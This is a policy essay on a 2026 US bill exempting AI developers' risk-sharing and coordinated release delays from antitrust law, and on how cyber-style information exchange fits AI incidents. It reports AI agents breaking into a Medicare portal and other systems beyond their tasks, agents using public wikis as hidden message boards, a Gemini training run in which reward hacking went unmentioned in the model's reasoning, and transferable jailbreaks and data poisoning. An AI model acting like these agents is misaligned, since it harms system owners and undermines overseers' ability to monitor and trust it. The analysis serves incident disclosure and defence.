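On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, led it in the House. It covers six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distills, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
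- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to have a significant effect on security or on national public health or safety.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above.
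- Someone gains unauthorized access to AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or for the benefit of one of the four countries.

The bill would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. Companies could exchange information and assistance about these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce them. The table applies the exemption for exchanging information and assistance to the four items.

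| Item | CISA 2015 | The July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen-credential indicator | Yes | Only if the break-in creates a substantial risk of a listed harm or benefits one of the four countries |
| Jailbreak for growing a virus | Doubtful | Yes, if it would substantially help someone make a weapon |
| Distillation accounts | Doubtful, unless the copier used stolen accounts | Yes, if the copier works for one of the four countries |
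| Model deceiving its testers | Probably not | Yes, if it substantially reduces the developer's ability to evaluate or control the model |

The bill would therefore fill most of the gaps for the gravest risks, but it would do little about more common ones, such as a jailbreak that helps fraudsters or an AI agent that deletes a bank's live accounts.

It also offers much less protection than CISA 2015, because it covers only antitrust. It doesn't override privacy laws, so a developer that shares users' names and payment details to expose a copier would still have to comply with them. It also gives developers no general protection against other lawsuits. If a developer told competitors that a model had deceived its testers, a customer later harmed by the model could try to use that disclosure in court.

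Companies that relied on the exemption would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that only an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. Companies that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The bill also states that its provisions on exchanging information don't permit price fixing, dividing up markets, monopolizing, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information.

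The ban on boycotts could cause legal trouble for developers that act together against distillation. If one developer sends two others a list of suspicious accounts and each decides for itself whether to close them, the exemption should apply. If all three agree in advance to close every account on the list, a customer wrongly shut out could call the agreement a boycott.

These prohibitions don't apply to the half of the bill that covers delays. The drafters may have left them out because an agreement to hold back products is close to what antitrust law normally forbids, so a strict list of prohibitions could have canceled the exemption. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, overstates the prohibitions' scope by presenting them as covering the whole bill.

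Companies planning a delay would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, describing the risk and what they proposed to restrict, but they wouldn't need approval. Suppose three developers want to withhold their next models from the public for 60 days so that power companies can first use the models to find flaws in the power companies' software. The developers could send the notice on Monday morning and begin the delay that afternoon. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so customers might never learn from it why the models were late.

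The attorney general could ask a court for an injunction against the companies. The exemption wouldn't protect them if they failed to prove their purpose, or if the government showed that their actions would probably increase AI risks overall. Private plaintiffs could still sue over conduct outside the exemption.

The bill has no expiration date. Developers would avoid the repeated renewal deadlines that CISA 2015 has faced, but Congress would never have to review how developers had used the exemption.

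### The June amendment and the defense bill

Latta had filed a similar text on June 18, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have added the exemption to a larger bill. The amendment also dealt with coordinated delay, but it protected exchanges of information and assistance "for the exclusive purpose of coordinating strategies". The July bill is clearer and goes further because it protects the agreements themselves.

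The June text also gave enforcers more power than the July bill does. It required companies to notify both the attorney general and the FTC, and either could remove the protection by determining that the companies were acting in bad faith or were otherwise unreasonably anticompetitive. The July bill leaves the FTC out of the notice and injunction provisions and requires the attorney general to make the case in court. These changes would make the exemption harder for officials to withdraw and therefore much more dependable for developers.

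The July bill lists theft and distillation by foreign countries as the first risk, where the June text listed weapons. The June text also covered damage to critical infrastructure that threatened national economic security, which the July bill doesn't mention. So an AI failure that disrupted bank payments without endangering anyone's health might have fit the June text better.

Senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that they had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but the attempt failed. The separate July bill doesn't seem to have advanced since its introduction.

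### Who wants an exemption

The bill has unusually broad support. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, lists endorsers including Google, the health industry's information-sharing center, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argues that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". That is a good argument for an exemption even if you doubt that antitrust law is the real obstacle.

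The best evidence that antitrust concerns hold AI developers back from cooperating comes from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director. Just Security reports that he testified that these concerns had made members cautious even about discussing ways to spot distillation, and had kept them from discussing a response to it at all. His testimony is compatible with Bloomberg's April report that three members were sharing information about copying, since they could have been comparing signs of it without planning a joint response. Meserole also said that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Those figures indicate what is at stake, but they don't measure how much of the lead an antitrust exemption would save.

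The testimony has some weight, though the Forum's members would benefit from the exemption. The article isn't neutral either, because its authors had proposed similar legislation through the Law Reform Institute, which gave the sponsors input on the bill. The article acknowledges that rivalry may also limit cooperation.

OpenAI has said that it needs no exemption. A company with its legal resources may need less reassurance than a start-up, but its statement weakens the claim that antitrust law is the main obstacle for every developer. Of the six companies in the Forum's exchange, only Google is on Schiff's list of endorsers.

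Opponents include the Treasury secretary and the FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits to AI development. He isn't against all official guidance, since he voted in 2024 against withdrawing the old guidelines. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, and the administration saw the request as an attempt to protect the companies' position. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

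The critics have a point about delay, which could let the leading companies earn money from their existing models for longer, with less pressure to improve them or cut prices. But the objection is much weaker when applied to sharing facts. A jailbreak report doesn't stop a newcomer from releasing a better model, and the exemption would be open to small developers too. Incumbents could still gain an unfair advantage by sharing useful reports only among themselves, but they can do that without the bill.

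### How one argument swallowed the other

Supporters and critics have emphasized different parts of the same bill. Supporters have mostly presented it as a defense against China, including a way to catch spies. Banks's press release leaves delayed releases out of its list of key provisions, although Schiff's includes them. Critics have mostly attacked the idea of a coordinated slowdown, which they describe as a cartel. Anthropic had made that idea more prominent by saying it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

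Letting developers share information is connected to letting them delay releases together. Just Security's article points out that one developer can't protect a new ability from copying by limiting access to its model if a competitor immediately sells a similar model to everyone. Several developers might therefore have to limit their releases together. They might also want to give the government more than the 30 days of early access in the June executive order, but fear losing ground if they did so alone. These are reasons to consider an exemption for delay, but developers could be allowed to exchange jailbreaks before that question is decided.

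In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts only about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. One warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that reduce competition. Another preferred guidance because officials can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber doesn't say how many experts answered, and their answers are weak evidence of what they would think of an exemption for sharing information.

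The Chamber has campaigned to renew CISA 2015, which already includes an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. It can consistently support that exemption and oppose one for slowdowns in AI development.

Guidance could settle many lawyers' doubts about sharing, and the agencies could issue it without waiting for Congress. It wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states, which is partly why Congress went further in 2015 than the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats. To protect sharing, Congress could pass only the first half of the July bill or update the definitions in CISA 2015. Updating CISA would probably be better for developers that need to share users' details, because the act's privacy rules and protection from lawsuits would also apply to them.

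Who should be able to order a slowdown is a separate question. Felstead suggests that Congress could require developers to stop when their models reach specified danger thresholds. That would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies obeying a law aren't conspiring with one another.

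## Where the cyber model fits AI misuse and failure, and where it does not

Legal protection removes a reason to stay silent, but it doesn't give developers anything worth sharing or any assurance of getting something back. In cybersecurity, exchange among companies has worked best under five conditions:

- Members face the same outside enemy, so a break-in at one company is a warning to its rivals.
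- Recipients can use the information at once, as the second bank did when it blocked the intruder's address.
- The information comes in a common format that software can read.
- Sending it brings the sender little blame.
- Members have something to exchange often, which makes it costly to lose a partner's trust by withholding.

Companies sometimes share without all five, as when they describe a break-in to a sector center. But such accounts are rare and embarrassing, and reports of AI failures resemble them much more than they resemble reports of an attacker's address.

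The table applies the conditions to five cases. Two involve AI misuse: a network of accounts that criminals use to abuse chatbots, and a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. The other three are AI failures. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, Google made a mistake in training a model and published the results that October, and a consulting firm that had used AI delivered a report with invented references.

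| Case | Outside enemy | Usable at once | Common format | Little blame | Frequent exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive accounts | Yes | Yes, with checks | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak | Usually | For testing, less so for repair | Partly | Some blame | Yes |
| Medicare breach | Not for OpenAI | Mainly by the portal's owner | Only for the portal's flaw | No | Uncertain |
| Training mistake | No | Only by other developers | No | Some blame | Rarely |
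| Consulting firm's report | No | Hardly | No | No | No |

### Abusive accounts

Abusive accounts fit the cyber model about as well as phishing does. A fraud ring that loses its accounts at one company can open new ones at another, so the companies face a common adversary. The same kinds of clues that expose people copying AI models, such as shared addresses and payment cards, are useful here, and existing formats such as STIX can describe many of them. Sharing a report also does little harm to the sender's reputation, since every large service attracts abusers and the report shows that the company caught some.

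The main difficulty is false matches. Suppose a developer has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to a fraud ring, and another developer sends it a block of IP addresses that the ring uses. The block matches 900 of the ring's accounts. It also matches one in a thousand of the other accounts, because people in the same dormitory or on the same VPN can share an address. That adds about 10,000 innocent accounts, so only about 8% of the matches belong to the ring.

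A second clue removes nearly all the false matches. If a payment pattern matches half of the ring's accounts and one in a thousand of the others, and the two clues are independent, about 450 of the ring's accounts match both, along with about ten innocent ones. A developer can use a single clue immediately to decide which accounts to examine, but closing every account that matched it would mostly punish innocent people.

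### How far flaws transfer between models

A jailbreak report is of little use to a developer whose model the prompt doesn't affect. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used software to find odd-looking strings that made small open models answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on several commercial chatbots, though much more often on OpenAI's GPT models than on some others. The researchers suggested this was because Vicuna, a small model they had used, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

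If that explanation is right, a company that distills a competitor's model may copy some of its weaknesses too. Developers have long since replaced the models in that experiment, so its success rates are weak evidence about current ones. But the unevenness is a good reason for recipients to test each prompt before spending time on a defense. They can start testing as soon as the report arrives, which is why jailbreaks do fairly well in the table.

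Planted training data can also affect several developers. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get past the model's safeguards. Any other developer that trained on the same repositories could have picked it up. The paper also cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

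A list of such documents would work much like a list of file hashes, because other developers could search their training data for those documents the same day. Removing the behavior from a model that had already learned it would take longer. Banerjee and Aarne want an AI-ISAC in which frontier developers and national security agencies warn each other of attacks like this. Their proposal fits the cyber model well because it concerns a deliberate attacker, but for the same reason it offers little guidance on accidents.

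The cyber model seems to fit accidents more loosely. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agent was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. The two cases apparently shared no malicious prompt or attacker's address, but another developer could still learn from them to check that its own tests are actually isolated. Two similar accidents don't show how common the problem is, but they make it hard to dismiss either one as a peculiarity of one company's model.

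### Coordinated disclosure for AI flaws

Flaws that affect many models seem suited to the approach of CERT/CC, which has spent decades coordinating software makers' repairs of shared flaws. Researchers have tried to adapt its methods to AI. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, call for standard flaw reports, legal protection for outside researchers who follow agreed rules, and a better way to get reports to everyone affected. *FLARE-AI* (2026) proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, meant to connect existing separate channels. It argues that coordination is especially hard when one flaw affects several models or providers.

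CERT/CC has found that part of the difficulty is identifying the maker. Suppose a jailbreak works on a medical chatbot. One company may have trained the underlying model, another may have adapted it for medicine, and a hospital may have written the instructions the chatbot follows. Any of the three might be able to block the prompt, and each could reasonably think one of the others should do it. If the original developer released the model for anyone to download, there may also be thousands of copies it can't update.

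Reports of AI flaws are also harder to check. A flaw in a given version of a program usually works the same way each time, while a jailbreak may succeed on three attempts out of ten. The developer may also have changed the model since the researcher tried it. A useful report would therefore have to state the exact model, its settings and instructions, the number of attempts and the number that succeeded. This is a strong argument for the standard reports that Longpre and colleagues want.

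It is also less clear when a developer has finished the repair. *FLARE-AI* cites Vultron, a formal model from 2022 for tracking disclosures that involve many parties. A coordinator needs to know whether each maker has received the report, prepared a fix and released it. For a jailbreak, whether a fix is ready is a matter of degree. If extra training cuts a prompt's success rate from 40% to 2%, someone who can make 100 independent attempts still has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 10%.

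So a developer may have to combine training with monitoring, and an embargo that ends when everyone has a fix might never end. A fixed deadline, such as CERT/CC's 45 days, would avoid that, but when it expired, the coordinator would have to decide whether to publish a prompt that still worked on some models. It could describe the weakness publicly and keep the prompt private. Users would then know less than they do about an ordinary software flaw, but most couldn't have repaired the model anyway.

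### The agent in the Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. The table uses dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

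| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw in the portal | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | 92 |

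The breach produced two pieces of information. One was a flaw in the portal that let an outsider run commands on the server without a password. Coordinated disclosure exists for such flaws, and OpenAI more or less followed it by writing to an inbox where the public can report security problems. Services Australia could use the information immediately, and its staff began repairs while still investigating.

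OpenAI's own agent had already used the flaw when the company reported it. An ordinary tip from a researcher gives an agency the chance to fix a flaw before an intruder uses it, but this tip came from the company responsible for the intrusion. The agency's staff checked the inbox once a day, which is reasonable for tips from strangers but slow for news of a break-in. OpenAI's email explained what the model had done, so the company wasn't hiding it. But the email described a "security vulnerability" and went to the people who handle vulnerabilities, and it took another nine days to reach the officials who deal with national incidents.

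For the victim, an intrusion by an AI agent is much like any other. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on July 16, five days before OpenAI took responsibility and, according to Lau and colleagues, before Hugging Face knew whose agent was involved. It could warn others without knowing whether the intruder was a person or a program. The cyber model therefore works reasonably well for the victims of a runaway agent, provided they notice the intrusion, which Services Australia seems not to have done until OpenAI told it.

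The model works less well for the developer. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) calls the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and offers to help work out how developers and governments should identify and disclose such behavior. Other developers would have little use for the address of OpenAI's server. They could learn more from how OpenAI found the breach, in a review of billions of past agent runs. If OpenAI told them which patterns it had searched for, they could run the same search on their own records. Those patterns would be the closest thing to a detection rule for AI failure, and sharing them would reveal less about the Australian agency than a full account of the breach.

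### Google's training mistake

Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which is cheating on a task, such as changing a test instead of making the program pass it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the written reasoning too.

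The penalty made the model mention cheating less without making it more honest. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, but words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning, so someone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought training was going well. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a fair guide to how often the model cheated, silent cheating roughly quadrupled, from 112 cases for every 1,000 hacks at the start to 459 out of 1,260 at the end.

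In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But this was a single small run, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in another company's model.

Other developers can use the finding when they plan a training run, but it doesn't identify anything or anyone to block. Vetted groups and color labels exist largely because attackers might read a warning, and this one is of little use to an attacker. Google could therefore publish it, which also gave it to universities and small developers that no private exchange would have admitted. Publication was easier because the run wasn't part of any production model. The same mistake in a product with millions of users would have been much more embarrassing, and we can't tell from one published example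 whether Google or anyone else would have been as open about it.

### A failure at a business that uses AI

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an entry on a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for an Australian government department, which paid A$439,000 for it. Australian academics reported that it cited works that didn't exist and misquoted a court judgment. Deloitte later issued a corrected version, refunded part of the fee and acknowledged that it had made limited use of generative AI.

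This case meets none of the five conditions. No attacker was involved, Deloitte looked careless, and its competitors could hope to win its clients. Those competitors already knew to check their references, so they didn't need a warning from a sharing center. The AI's developer might have learned something from the prompts that produced the errors, but Deloitte had no obvious reason to send them.

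A different kind of business failure could fit the cyber model much better. If a bank's AI agent deletes live accounts, other banks may be using the same agent with the same permissions and would want a warning. FS-ISAC can already warn them without naming the bank. The bank could also report the problem to the agent's maker, as it would a flaw in any other product. The fit therefore depends largely on whether the failure comes from a product many businesses use or from one firm's careless use of it. The business often can't tell which at first because it sees only its own case.

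### Objections to copying the model

A developer that reports an AI failure exposes a flaw in its own product, whereas a company that reports a cyberattack can at least blame the attacker. Sharing centers usually deal with embarrassment by hiding the sender's name, but in a group of six developers, each recipient has only five candidates, and a detail about how the model works could easily identify the right one. A neutral coordinator could wait until it had several similar reports and share only the common lesson, although that would delay the first warning. Developers have published some embarrassing cases under their own names, as Anthropic and Google did in 2026, but embarrassment probably still influences which cases they publish and when.

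There is also no agreed format for describing a failure. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, identifies common terminology as one of its priorities. People can write a format, as the cyber world did with STIX. It could record the model, its tools and permissions, what it was supposed to do and what it did. This would make cases easier to count and search, but companies couldn't act on them automatically, as a firewall can when it blocks an address shared in STIX. A person would still have to read about each failure and decide whether it could happen at their company.

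Publishing the details of an incident can help people misuse AI, but the danger varies greatly from case to case. A working jailbreak is immediately useful to criminals, and the flaw in the Medicare portal was useful to them until someone repaired it. Learning that an AI agent had found the flaw helped attackers much less, since they already knew that AI could find flaws. Google's training results gave them almost nothing. The danger justifies withholding particular prompts and technical steps for a time, but it is a poor reason to keep a whole incident secret. A developer can label the parts of a report separately, as the water utility could have done with its intruder's address.

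Another worry is that a few firms hold most of the information. Gekker and colleagues note that a small number of private companies do most AI development and face threats from governments that none can handle alone. If one of six members sends nothing, an exchange may lose much of what is known about frontier models. The US government's indicator service had a similar weakness when one agency stopped supplying data. But outsiders hold some of the evidence. Independent researchers find jailbreaks, and the victims of an agent have their own logs.

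An exchange among developers also leaves out the businesses that use their models and the people those models affect. Developers can partly correct this by telling their customers about incidents, and sector centers could pass general lessons to hospitals and water utilities, much as WaterISAC plans to do with software flaws from Gold Eagle. The public has no comparable channel and depends on sources like the AI Incident Database, which can list only what somebody has already disclosed or discovered. People who lose a benefit or a job because of an AI error may never learn that AI was involved, so they can't report it.

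Experts in Gekker and colleagues' paper ranked improved sharing of information and incidents second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security. Some of the paper's authors sell AI security services, but they don't list sharing among the recommendations that would benefit their business. The rankings show that people in the field want more sharing, but not whether the experts expected developers to describe their own failures.

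### Why developers want reporting kept separate

The Frontier Model Forum expects companies to share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report. Their lawyers would probably want to approve every message, so a warning about a jailbreak might arrive days late or with too little detail for anyone to test the prompt. Cybersecurity offers some support for this, since FS-ISAC and CISA 2015 both keep information sharing partly separate from regulation.

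The Forum also warns that information can fail to reach the people who need it when nobody is clearly responsible for receiving it. In the Medicare case, for example, Services Australia had an inbox for security researchers, but apparently nobody had decided where an AI developer should report that its own agent had broken into a government system. A private exchange wouldn't have solved this, because OpenAI could have told the other five companies about the breach on August 12 without Services Australia being notified.

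Private exchange could make such delays worse if companies came to treat it as a substitute for telling victims and authorities. There is no public evidence that the Forum's members have done this. But a company that has briefed its peers can more easily feel that it has handled an incident responsibly, and can say so to the press. Keeping sharing separate from reporting protects against this only if the reporting channel exists and has its own rules. Developers who oppose mixing the two should therefore not object to a separate duty to report, although they may well object to how broad it is.

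Recent incidents are a strong reason not to rely entirely on voluntary exchange. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used publicly editable websites as message boards, which the company acknowledged after Reuters had reported that a swarm of them had taken over a German site. Hugging Face disclosed its own break-in before OpenAI did, and academics found the errors in Deloitte's report. OpenAI did disclose the Medicare breach itself, but nearly a month after its security team had recorded it. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports the government's anger at the delay. OpenAI then apologized and named four Australian agencies that its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

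These cases show that outsiders sometimes learn of a serious AI failure before the developer says anything. A developer that expects this has some reason to come forward early, but much less if the failure happened in a private test and left no traces on anyone else's computers. The cases can't show what share of failures developers disclose, because the failures that nobody disclosed or discovered are missing.

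Proposals in Congress deal with only part of this. In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a system for reporting AI safety incidents, but reporting would be voluntary. The House version of the annual defense bill would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Defense Department, with protection for whistleblowers. Similar protection could be useful at AI developers, because employees are often the only people who would know that a company was withholding information. In the repeated-exchange example, it would raise the chance that others notice the withholding.

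A legal duty to report would also have limits. Suppose OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of finding it, the period the US plans to use for serious incidents at critical infrastructure companies. The Australian government would have heard by August 15, 26 days sooner than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before that, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done.
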